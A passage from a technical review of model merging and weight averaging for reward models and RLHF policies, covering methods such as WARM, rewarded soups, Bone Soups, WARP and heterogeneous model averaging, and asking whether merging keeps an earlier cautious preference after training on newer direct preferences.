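Ramé and colleagues suggested that WARM could "seamlessly support iterative and evolving preferences", since weight averaging had reduced forgetting in other settings. They did not test this, and several of them later averaged policies instead, in a method called WARP. No published experiment appears to have merged reward models trained on successive preference datasets and then measured agreement with the earlier dataset. Developers who have updated reward models on successive datasets have used other methods. Nie and colleagues kept adding new batches to the training data, and *HPSv3++* restricted the new gradients.

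Some experiments have merged models of different, coexisting preferences. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges value models, which estimate the eventual reward while a policy is still writing and so guide its choice of words. For one trade-off involving harmlessness, the Pareto front of the merged models was nearly identical to that of a prediction ensemble. For a trade-off involving humour, the ensemble was slightly better with one of the two kinds of value model. These results suggest that merging models of different preferences can work nearly as well as ensembling them, but they do not rule out squared weights. Weights of λ² and (1 − λ)² can produce the same balance between two norms as λ and 1 − λ do at a different λ, so the two fronts can coincide even if each norm has become weaker.

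*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing conflicting datasets. It uses federated learning, which keeps each annotator's data private. In each round, copies of the model are trained on a few annotators' data, one copy per annotator, and a server averages the copies into a new shared model.

In the main simulation, 40 artificial annotators formed four equal groups with opposite tastes in answers (elementary or PhD-level, humorous or serious). After 200 rounds, the shared reward model agreed with the annotators on 50.4% of pairs, no better than chance. But after ten more training steps on one annotator's data, its accuracy for that annotator averaged 93.5%. A model trained on the pooled data also started near chance, but the same ten steps raised its accuracy to just 52.2%.

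Kim and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a reward model learns. All the annotators' copies had to detect whether an answer was humorous, and averaging reinforced this ability. The copies differed only in whether humour should raise or lower the score, and averaging cancelled out those differences. If the developer's merged model in the running case has lost its preference for caution, it may still be able to detect caution, and training on a small store of old pairs may quickly restore the preference. The restored model would then favour the old norm wherever it conflicts with the new one.

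The relative sizes of the groups affected accuracy. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 annotators, accuracy was about 62% after ten steps of further training, because the shared model had moved too far towards the majority. Doubling the number of rounds raised accuracy to 90.6%.

Kim and colleagues also used real preferences from 34 annotators of Reddit summaries. Before any personal training, the averaged model agreed with the annotators on 60.8% of pairs, compared with 58.1% for a model trained on the pooled data. With the larger Gemma-2B, the figures were 71.3% and 64.7%. Repeated averaging can therefore do better than joint training when annotators disagree. The developer in the running case would merge only once, after two complete training runs, and this experiment doesn't show that a single merge would do as well.

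### Merging a reward model with another kind of model

A reward model can also gain abilities from a model that was never trained on preference pairs. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with language models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, all built from the same pre-trained LLaMA-2 7B. The domain model had a weight of λ = 0.35 when they averaged the transformer layers and the embeddings of tokens in both models' vocabularies. The scoring head came from the reward model alone, since the domain model had none.

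Merging the reward model with the mathematics model MAmmoTH raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy on code pairs rose from 78.9% to 84.1%. When the merged model chose the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, 40.5% of its choices were correct, up from 35.3%. Lin and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5, because accuracy fell when the domain model's share was large. They tested only 7B models and did not train a policy with the merged reward model.

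It is harder to tell whether the reward model kept its original preferences. Accuracy on ordinary chat pairs rose from 95.8% to 96.1%, which is a good sign. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat pairs and from 44.6% to 43.8% on safety pairs, but the original model was already below chance on both, so it had little ability to lose there. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) extends the approach to images by merging a text reward model with a model that can process images. It uses 400 preference examples to choose the merging coefficient.

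Merging to recover abilities lost in preference training worked badly in a recent test. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that judge generated images. Training on human preferences had damaged the models' ability to count objects and to tell which caption fits a picture. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, scored 66.9% on one caption test, compared with 83.4% for the model it came from.

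Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on preferences and merged it with the original model. On preference pairs, the merged models scored above a straight line between the two models' accuracies, as linear mode connectivity predicts, but never above the fine-tuned model. On the visual tests, they fell below the line and did especially badly when the fine-tuned model's share was small. The scoring head may be part of the reason, because it was trained on the fine-tuned model's features, not the original's.

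Su and colleagues succeeded with more data where merging had failed. They turned existing visual tests into pairs with one image and two captions, only one of them correct, and mixed these into the preference training. The resulting model was better at both visual understanding and predicting preferences. Visual understanding is an ability, not an earlier preference, but the experiment has the same structure as the running case because the two models were well connected on the new data, yet merging did not restore what the new training had damaged.

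## Can one averaged policy serve two sets of preferences?

A developer can also train a separate policy on each preference and merge the policies. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tested this a year before WARM, training one policy for each of several rewards and averaging the policies' weights. All the rewards existed from the start and none replaced another, so the experiments measured how well one policy can satisfy two preferences at once, not how well it retains an earlier one.

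### One policy per reward

The developer copies a single SFT model once for each reward and trains each copy with reinforcement learning on its reward alone. The developer then averages the weights of these specialists at many values of λ, uses each averaged model to answer validation prompts, and keeps the λ that gives the best answers. In the running case, one specialist would learn from a cautious reward model and the other from a direct one.

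The usual alternative is to mix the rewards before training:

$$R_\mu = (1-\mu)R_1 + \mu R_2$$

where μ is the second reward's share. Every compromise then needs its own training run, so trying 11 values of μ takes 11 runs. With two rewards, a soup needs two runs for any number of compromises.

The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that the specialists are linearly connected on every reward:

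$$R_k\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)R_k(\theta_1)+\lambda R_k(\theta_2) \qquad \text{for } k = 1, 2$$

This is the zero-barrier condition with reward in place of loss, and it has to hold for both rewards at once. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the merged policies form the Pareto front, meaning that no policy from the same training procedure does better on one reward without doing worse on the other. If it is true, then for any mix R_μ some λ gives the best policy, but the hypothesis does not determine which λ.

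Both hypotheses hold in a simple case. Suppose each reward is highest at its own specialist and falls with the squared distance from it, at a rate η₁ for the first reward and η₂ for the second. Let Δ₁ be the amount of the first reward lost by moving all the way to the second specialist, and Δ₂ the reverse. Then the merged policy scores

$$R_1 = R_1(\theta_1) - \lambda^2\Delta_1, \qquad R_2 = R_2(\theta_2) - (1-\lambda)^2\Delta_2$$

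At λ = ½, each reward loses a quarter of its gap, where a straight line would lose half. The best λ for the mix R_μ is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu\,\eta_2}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1+\mu\,\eta_2}$$

This equals μ only if the two rewards fall equally fast. If the second falls four times as fast, an equal mix of rewards requires λ = 0.8.

In a real network, the two rewards may be sensitive to different weights. Each weight then has its own best λ, so a single λ for the whole network achieves less than the best possible combined reward. Ramé and colleagues bounded this shortfall for quadratic rewards using the largest ratio M between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. For an equal mix and equal gaps, the bound is about 3% of the gap when M = 2 and 17% when M = 10. They assumed that each specialist has maximized its own reward and that the specialists' weights are close enough for a quadratic approximation.

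### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Ramé and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on LLaMA-7B using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The soups' rewards were above the straight line between the two specialists' rewards on both news articles and Reddit posts, as the first hypothesis predicts.

They tested the second hypothesis by comparing the soups with policies trained on mixed rewards. They measured each front by its hypervolume, here the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The mixed-reward policies did somewhat better on news summaries (0.340 versus 0.367), while the soup did marginally better on Reddit summaries (1.176 versus 1.186) and required much less training.

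The summaries were only 16 to 32 tokens long. For an article about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness specialist mentioned the killing of suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The accuracy specialist wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. The merged policies wrote grammatical summaries that fell between these two, and only some mentioned the no-go zones.

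The paper also covers technical answers, film reviews and a general assistant. The reward models for these tasks all scored answers on adequacy and differed mainly in architecture and training, so these tests involved less of a trade-off than the summaries did.

Outside language, one test trained a simulated humanoid to run, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised forceful movements. The soups again beat the straight line, though a policy trained on an equal mix of the two rewards did slightly better. Another test used two reward models that score the beauty of images. Giving the second specialist a 10% or 20% share raised the score even on the first specialist's own reward. That cannot happen in the quadratic case, where each specialist is already the best possible policy for its reward, so the first specialist must have fallen short of that optimum.

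The soups still worked well on news summaries and image captions after twice as many training steps. Similarity between the rewards mattered more than training length, as the soups did worse relative to mixed-reward training when the rewards were less alike. Ramé and colleagues expected worse results for rewards that directly oppose each other.

They also found evidence against the strict form of the second hypothesis. On image captions, they trained an extra policy on the equal mix and interpolated between it and each specialist. This gave a better front than interpolating between the specialists alone, so some of the best compromises were not on the straight line between the specialists.

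### Why averaging specialists can miss the best compromise

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain this failure with a model that has only two weights, x and y:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The first specialist ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). For an equal mix of the rewards, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Weights (x, y) | Mixed reward |
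|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |
| Specialists merged at λ = ½ | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Specialists merged at the best λ, 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Two models trained on mixed rewards, merged equally | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |

The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, but both are equally sensitive to x. The best compromise therefore moves 80% of the way to the second specialist in y and 50% of the way in x, but a single λ must move the same fraction in both. Choosing λ well still recovers about 70% of the reward that the equal merge loses, so most of the loss in this example comes from setting λ = μ.

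To recover the rest, Xie and colleagues train one model on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and the other on the reverse, before merging them. The models end up at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Each has already balanced the rewards separately in x and in y during training, so the merge only has to cover the short distance between them, where the curve of best compromises is almost straight.

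The models' shares then have to reflect the rewards they were trained on. If each model's main reward has a share β in its training, the second model's share in the merge is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu-(1-\beta)}{2\beta-1}$$

With β = 0.6, an equal mix gives λ = ½. But a developer who wants only the first reward has μ = 0 and gets λ = −2, so the first model's share is 3 and the merge extrapolates far beyond both models. In the example, it lands at (1, 0.06), far from the first specialist at (1, 1). Mixed-reward models may therefore work better for a developer who wants a compromise than for one who wants to recover the old norm almost entirely.

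In real language models, Xie and colleagues found the opposite at the extremes. Models extrapolated from the mixed-reward models beat the specialists even on the specialists' own rewards. They attribute this to steadier training, since a second reward can offset the mistakes of the first. A policy trained for factual accuracy alone moved away from the SFT model faster, and its KL divergence reached the limit that triggered early stopping.

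The method also beat rewarded soups on the main comparison. Xie and colleagues measure hypervolume from a poor reference point, so higher is better. With LLaMA-2-7B, it rose from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness against humour, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two rewards on Reddit summaries. With T5-large, a smaller model that wrote long answers to questions, the gains on three trade-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07. The new method's answers also did better on one of these trade-offs when GPT-4 judged them, but the study had no human judges.

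Mixed rewards may not explain the whole gain. The method also moves the merged weights further from the SFT model, and this step alone improved the helpfulness–harmlessness front. The formula for λ mattered too. When Xie and colleagues kept the mixed-reward models but set λ = μ, the result did worse than rewarded soups on one of the three question-answering trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two.

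*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging very different specialist models can produce a policy that does poorly on every reward. *Merge and Guide*, by the same group as *Bone Soups*, argues that weights control the answer too indirectly because so much computation lies between the two. Its method therefore also uses value models.

### How to choose λ

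The simplest rule is to set the merging coefficients equal to the preference weights (λ = μ). Ramé and colleagues found that both this rule and a search on validation data were close to optimal on image captions. The quadratic case suggests that the rule's success depends on how sensitive each reward is to the model's weights, and later results are less favourable. *RecSoup* (2026), which merges recommender systems, consistently obtained a lower hypervolume with λ = μ than with learned coefficients.

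The best λ also varies between prompts. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tried many values of λ on each prompt and kept the one with the highest mixed reward. Compared with using λ = μ for every prompt, this raised the reward by up to 13.1% when helpfulness competed with safety, and by up to 24.7% on news summaries. These figures are upper limits, because picking the best-scoring answer for each prompt also favors answers that scored well by chance.

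Kong and colleagues explain that a risky question needs much more of the safety specialist than a harmless one does. Likewise, a question about chest pain may need a different share of the cautious policy than one about a cold. In their method, a small network sets the shares separately in each layer, based on the text being processed. This did better than fixed shares, but it requires keeping all the specialists' adapters loaded instead of producing a single merged policy. Separate training on each mix of rewards still did better on one of the three tasks, a conversational assistant.

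Choosing one fixed λ by validation, in steps of 0.1, requires 11 merges with two models and 66 with three. With 29 models, it would require more than 470 million, so a developer needs another way to find each model's share.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer them from a user's choices between pairs of answers, a method they call Bayesian Pairwise Merging. For each pair, they calculate the difference dₜ between the two answers' scores on every reward t, and scale the differences so that the largest has size 1. They assume that the user gives each reward a weight wₜ, with the weights summing to one, and prefers answer A with probability

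$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_t w_t d_t\Big)$$

A small τ means the user chooses consistently. The method starts with a prior that gives all rewards the same expected weight, updates it with the observed choices, and uses the posterior mean as the merging coefficients. With no observed choices, it gives the equal merge.

Shen and colleagues tested this with 29 specialists for radiology summaries, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. Language models played most of the users, both making the choices and judging the results. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the method won after 100 choices per user:

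| Opponent | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO on the same choices | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

A hundred choices were thus enough to improve greatly on equal shares. The Bayesian weights varied less between samples of choices, but the simpler maximum-likelihood estimate, which drops the prior, usually produced answers that the simulated users liked more. In simulations that matched its assumptions, the Bayesian method's 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 choices. But intervals from the prior alone did about as well, so such small samples added little certainty.

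After 100 choices, DPO beat Shen and colleagues' method on all three tasks. After 500, their method won 57.6% of comparisons on radiology summaries, 49.0% on stories and 16.0% on captions. Training on new choices can therefore satisfy a new user better than merging existing specialists does. The comparison did not measure what the DPO-trained policies lost from earlier training.

The method must also assume that the user's reward weights are the best merging coefficients (λ = μ). A developer can avoid this assumption by choosing coefficients that make the merged model itself agree with the preference pairs, as *TPMM-DPO* does for successive checkpoints.

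For LoRA adapters, the effect of λ depends on which numbers the developer averages. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, BA. Shen and colleagues average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which gives

$$(1-\lambda)^2B_1A_1+\lambda^2B_2A_2+\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

Each specialist's own change is weighted by the square of its share, as in the toy model of WARM, and the expression also includes two cross terms that neither specialist learned. If the A matrices are identical, the expression reduces to the ordinary average. Otherwise, a developer who wants the ordinary average can multiply each adapter's matrices together first and then average the products.

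### When one reward is older than the other

Ramé and colleagues suggested that a developer could follow changing preferences by adjusting λ, and that soups could add new opinions without losing old behaviour, but they tested neither idea. Adjusting λ can only change the balance between preferences that already have a specialist, so a new norm still needs a new training run.

Their results apply most directly if the developer trains the direct policy from the original SFT model and still has the cautious policy. The age of the data doesn't affect the merge itself. The quadratic formulas require each policy to be at the peak of its own reward and the two policies' weights to be close, but they don't require separate training runs from the SFT model. So they can still hold if the developer trains the direct policy from the cautious one instead.

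Choosing λ is harder. In all these experiments, the researchers had both rewards available when they set it. A developer who has only the direct annotators' pairs would tend to choose a λ close to 1, because those pairs don't measure what the cautious policy contributes. Inferring the shares from the new annotators' choices has the same problem. The developer needs the old reward model or some stored old pairs, though not necessarily many. With 400 held-out cautious pairs and a retention of 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, precise enough for a rough choice of λ. *Bone Soups* needs the old reward earlier, while the new policy is training, so it is closer to joint retraining.

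The experiments also do not measure retention. Most report the average reward from the same reward models used to train the specialists, and Shen and colleagues report how often simulated users prefer one policy's answers to another's.

If the quadratic case is a fair guide, the first small share of the old policy brings the most benefit for the least loss. Giving the cautious policy 20% of the merge would recover 36% of the cautious reward that the direct policy had lost, and would lose 4% of what the direct policy had gained on its own reward. The next 20% would recover another 28% and lose another 12%. This favourable trade-off requires the two rewards to peak at different but nearby weights, and it disappears if one reward is the negative of the other.

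## Does pulling a policy back towards an earlier checkpoint protect what it had learned?

The easiest model to merge a policy with is one of its own earlier checkpoints, because the developer already has it. Averaging the two undoes part of the training between them. Several methods use this idea, mostly to protect what a model could do before RLHF.

What such a merge can protect depends on the checkpoint. In the running case, training first moved the weights from the SFT model by τ_cautious, which gave the cautious policy, and then by a further update u, which gave the direct policy. Pulling the direct policy halfway back gives

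$$\text{towards the cautious policy:}\quad \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \tau_{\text{cautious}} + \tfrac12 u$$

$$\text{towards the SFT model:}\quad \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \tfrac12\tau_{\text{cautious}} + \tfrac12 u$$

Pulling the policy towards the cautious policy leaves the cautious task vector intact, while pulling it towards the SFT model halves that vector along with the new update. Most tested methods pull towards an SFT or pre-trained model, both of which predate the cautious dataset in the running example.

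### WARP: an anchor that follows the policy

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages weights during reinforcement learning, between parallel runs, and between the result and the starting weights. The aim is to get more reward for a given KL divergence from the SFT model.

In the KL penalty, WARP replaces the fixed SFT model with an anchor that trails behind the policy. After each training step, the anchor moves a small fraction μ of the way towards the policy's current weights:

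$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \mu\,\theta$$

The anchor is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. Both the anchor and the policy start as the SFT model, whose direct share of the anchor after t steps is (1 − μ)ᵗ. At μ = 0.01, that share is 37% after 100 steps and below 10⁻³⁹ after 9,000 steps, the length of a standard run. The rest of the anchor is an average of the policy's weights from later steps, which in a long run are about 100 steps old on average.

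Suppose the policy moves at a steady pace in one direction. After 9,000 steps, it is 9,000 steps away from the SFT model but only about 100 steps from the anchor. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. If the developer in the running case began with the cautious policy as the anchor, that policy's direct share of the anchor would fall below 5% within 300 steps.

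Ramé and colleagues tested this on Google's open model Gemma 7B. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, although the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it while the divergence was low. The paper usually sets μ to 0.01 but lists 0.1 for this comparison, which would shorten the anchor's lag to about ten steps.

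### Spherical interpolation between parallel runs

WARP then merges two or more policies that began from the same weights and trained on the same reward, with the prompts in a different order. A linear average of such policies lies closer to the start than either of them does. If their task vectors δ₁ and δ₂ both have length l and the angle between them is Ω, the linear merge has a task vector of length

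$$l\sqrt{1-2(1-\cos\Omega)\,\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

Ramé and colleagues found angles close to 90°, so an equal merge keeps only 71% of the length. Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

When the task vectors are at 90° to each other and λ = ½, each is multiplied by sin 45° ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a linear average, and the merged vector has the full length l.

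In an equal merge of two policies, both factors equal 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)). The result is the linear average multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2), which makes it 41% longer when Ω is a right angle. Ramé and colleagues calculate Ω separately for each of the model's 28 layers, so the stretch can vary between layers. On Gemma, the spherical merge earned more reward than either policy at a slightly higher KL divergence, while the linear merge mainly lowered the divergence. Extending the linear merge beyond its normal end point made up part of the difference.

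The formula covers only two policies, so the paper merges larger groups one policy at a time, which it calls suboptimal. With three task vectors at right angles, this rule gives factors of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, so the last policy counts for less. The results still varied little in the paper's experiments.

If a developer trains a cautious and a direct policy separately, spherical interpolation would keep 71% of each task vector instead of half. This assumes that the two task vectors are also at right angles, which WARP's experiments can't confirm because they used a single reward. If the direct policy continues from the cautious one, there is less to gain, because its task vector is τ_cautious + u. When τ_cautious and u are perpendicular and equally long, the two task vectors are 45° apart and the equal merge is 1.08 τ_cautious + 0.54 u, close to the linear average of τ_cautious + 0.5 u. If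 the two task vectors point in opposing directions, spherical interpolation can do harm, because it magnifies whatever remains after they largely cancel. The factor on each vector reaches 1.93 at 150° and grows without limit towards 180°.

### Interpolation back towards the starting weights

The last kind of averaging in WARP pulls the merged policy back towards the weights from which its round of training began:

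$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

Ramé and colleagues usually keep only 30% of the update (η = 0.3). If two runs' task vectors are at right angles, each run then contributes only 0.3 × 0.71 ≈ 21% of its own weight change. This pulls the policy back towards the earlier checkpoint, offsetting the drift that the moving anchor allowed.

In the experiments, the KL divergence grew almost in proportion to η, while the reward rose steeply at first and then flattened. Discarding most of the update therefore removed a larger share of the divergence than of the reward gain. At the same divergence, the interpolated policies also earned more reward than checkpoints saved during training. By this measure, longer training followed by a stronger pull also did better than shorter training.

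The interpolated policy becomes the starting point for another round. After k rounds, the weights are

$$\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \eta\,(\delta^{(1)} + \delta^{(2)} + \dots + \delta^{(k)})$$

where δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the merged task vector from round i. Each round's lesson stays at 30% strength, because later pulls go only as far as the start of their own round. If every round ended with a pull towards the original SFT model, the earlier lessons would shrink each time. The first round's update would be at 30% after one round, 9% after two and 0.2% after five. A developer who updates a policy repeatedly should therefore pull each new version towards its immediate predecessor if the earlier preferences are to last.

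### What WARP's results measured

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds of WARP with two policies in each. They compared the results with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, on held-out prompts. An answer scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points if it was slightly better, better or much better than Mixtral's, and lost the same amounts if it was worse. A single run with the moving anchor averaged 0.07. The five rounds averaged 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, so scores stopped improving after the third. The first three rounds used 46,000 training steps across six runs, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run, and the extra compute may account for part of the improvement.

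They also compared the policy from the third round with Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release, on tests of ability:

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, third round |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

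These scores show that WARP produced a capable model, but not what the model retained, because they compare it with Gemma 1.1 rather than with the SFT model where training began.

Ramé and colleagues measured forgetting as KL divergence from the SFT model. This does not measure agreement with an earlier preference dataset, and WARP's experiments had no such dataset because every round maximised the same reward. In the running case, learning caution moved the policy away from the SFT model, so a later policy could lower its divergence by losing that caution, which would count as less forgetting.

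### Averaging to reduce the alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of general ability during preference training the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting as a drop in test scores, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one that a reward model scored highest for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily, while scores for commonsense reasoning rose at first and then fell.

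Lin and colleagues then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF at different ratios. At the same reward, the averaged models kept more ability than almost every alternative, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA adapters, and training the policy to imitate its earlier outputs.

Averaging also beat replay on commonsense reasoning and translation, though not on reading comprehension. The replayed pre-training text was up to four times the size of the RLHF data, but it covered only about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training set. This comparison is weak evidence about preferences, because a developer's cautious dataset may be no larger than the direct one, so a modest sample can cover a good part of it. Lin and colleagues note that replaying a fraction of the old data, such as a tenth, works well when the old and new datasets are similar in size.

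They split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as RLHF had made them. Their most useful finding was that averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and reading comprehension, so a trade-off between old and new learning is not inevitable in every part of a network.

To explain this, they use a simplified model in which two networks each rely on n features, nₒ of which they share, and every feature fails with probability p. Averaging helps more when the networks do similar tasks than when they do unrelated ones, and the difference is

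$$F\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\,(1-p)\sqrt{n}\right) - F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where F is an increasing function. The factor under the first root sign is 2 if the networks share no features and 1 if they share all of them, in which case the advantage disappears. Lin and colleagues suggest that the layers near the input do similar work in every task, such as representing words, so averaging gives them a wider set of useful features. The theory concerns classifiers with a single layer of features, and its extension to language models rests on the experiment with the three blocks.

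Their method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives each block k its own merging coefficient:

$$\theta^{[k]} = (1-\lambda_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{before}} + \lambda_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{after}}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lambda_k = \lambda$$

The developer fixes the coefficients' mean, λ, and looks for the coefficients that give the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues choose the coefficients that make the RLHF policy's answers most probable. Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gave a better trade-off than a uniform average. Three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more coefficients make it easier to overfit the reward.

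HMA was also applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and the commonsense and translation scores rose by less than a point. The win rate of a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, barely changed, from 11.3% to 11.5%.

HMA needs no old data, which is convenient but risky for a developer who wants to keep a particular preference. Only the fixed mean protects the earlier model, and the search can place the old weights wherever they reduce the new reward least. If caution depends mainly on the middle block, the search could take that block entirely from the direct policy and meet the required mean with the other blocks. As with a single λ, the developer needs some stored cautious pairs to choose the averaging ratios well.

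### Merging at every training step

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) got less favourable results from a single merge at the end of training. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, then merged each with its pre-DPO version. For Qwen1.5-7B, three ways of merging lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers, by 1.35 to 1.65 points from 11.66. The average over 12 tests of ability changed by −0.2 to +0.6. The merges also lowered the AlpacaEval score of the smaller Qwen model, but slightly raised that of LLaMA-3-8B.

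They therefore moved the merge into the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Their first version merged the whole policy with the SFT model at each step, which would have pulled it back repeatedly, but training was unstable. The version they adopted merges only the latest update. In its OnDARE form, the rule is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta^{(t)}) + \alpha\,F(\tau_{\text{SFT}})$$

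Here Δθ is the update an ordinary optimizer would make, τ_SFT is the SFT model's weights minus the pre-trained model's, and F randomly sets a share of the entries to zero. A second form, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries and resolves conflicts between their signs.

As written, this rule nudges every step in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took and no longer pulls the policy back. The added term stays the same size on average wherever the policy is, whereas a pull towards the SFT model would strengthen as the policy moved away. The best α was about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in a test on the smallest model, and large values made training unstable.

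OnDARE did better than the ordinary optimizer AdamW on all three models:

| Model | Ability average before DPO | After DPO with AdamW | After DPO with OnDARE | AlpacaEval gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 1.57 |

Lu and colleagues also used "forgetting" to mean lost ability, but ordinary DPO did not lower the average ability score for any model. Scores did fall in some categories, such as not switching languages mid-answer, where the 7B model went from 75.0 to 71.7. But OnDARE mostly added ability instead of preventing its loss. When they merged only every 5 to 200 steps, preference scores dropped markedly and ability scores dropped less, which suggests that frequent merging helps a model learn new preferences more than it helps retain old skills.

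The optimizer also has to keep a second set of weights in memory. A developer could replace τ_SFT with the cautious task vector so that each step on the direct data also reinforced caution, but Lu and colleagues did not try this with an earlier preference.

### Interpolating the reference policy

A developer can also leave the weights alone and interpolate the reference policy in the KL penalty. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from both the initial policy π₀ and the current policy πₜ, in proportions α and 1 − α. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty against

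$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y|x)^{1-\alpha}$$

This averages the two policies' log-probabilities, not their weights, so it requires running both models. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the initial policy gives the cautious one a probability of 80% while the current policy gives it 20%. With α = 0.1, a value that He and colleagues used in their tests, the reference gives it 25%, so the pull in any one update is weak.

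It does accumulate over many updates, as one can see by following the log-odds Lₜ between two answers to the same prompt. If their rewards differ by g and every update reaches its ideal solution, then

$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_0 + (1-\alpha)L_t + \frac{g}{\beta}$$

The log-odds stop changing once they are g/(αβ) away from L₀. A KL penalty of strength αβ against only the initial policy gives the same final log-odds. The current policy's share in the reference therefore makes each update smaller, and only the initial policy's share limits the total change. WARP's moving anchor has no fixed component, so WARP needs a separate pull back towards the start. When He and colleagues set α to zero, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never ended.

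He and colleagues' full method beat the initial policy in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The next-best method, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, beat it in 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summaries (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two methods were almost level on harmlessness. He and colleagues measured reward, win rates and KL divergence. A high win rate over the initial policy shows that the judge usually preferred the new answers, but the new policy may still have lost a preference that the initial policy had.

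### Starting RLHF from a merged model

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Actor Initialization*, merged models before reinforcement learning instead of during or after it. They wanted to apply RLHF to a ByteDance model that had learned long chains of reasoning by imitating a stronger model. Without merging, its answers became much shorter within the first few steps and never recovered. They therefore averaged this reasoning model equally with an instruction-following model, and then mixed in the pre-trained model:

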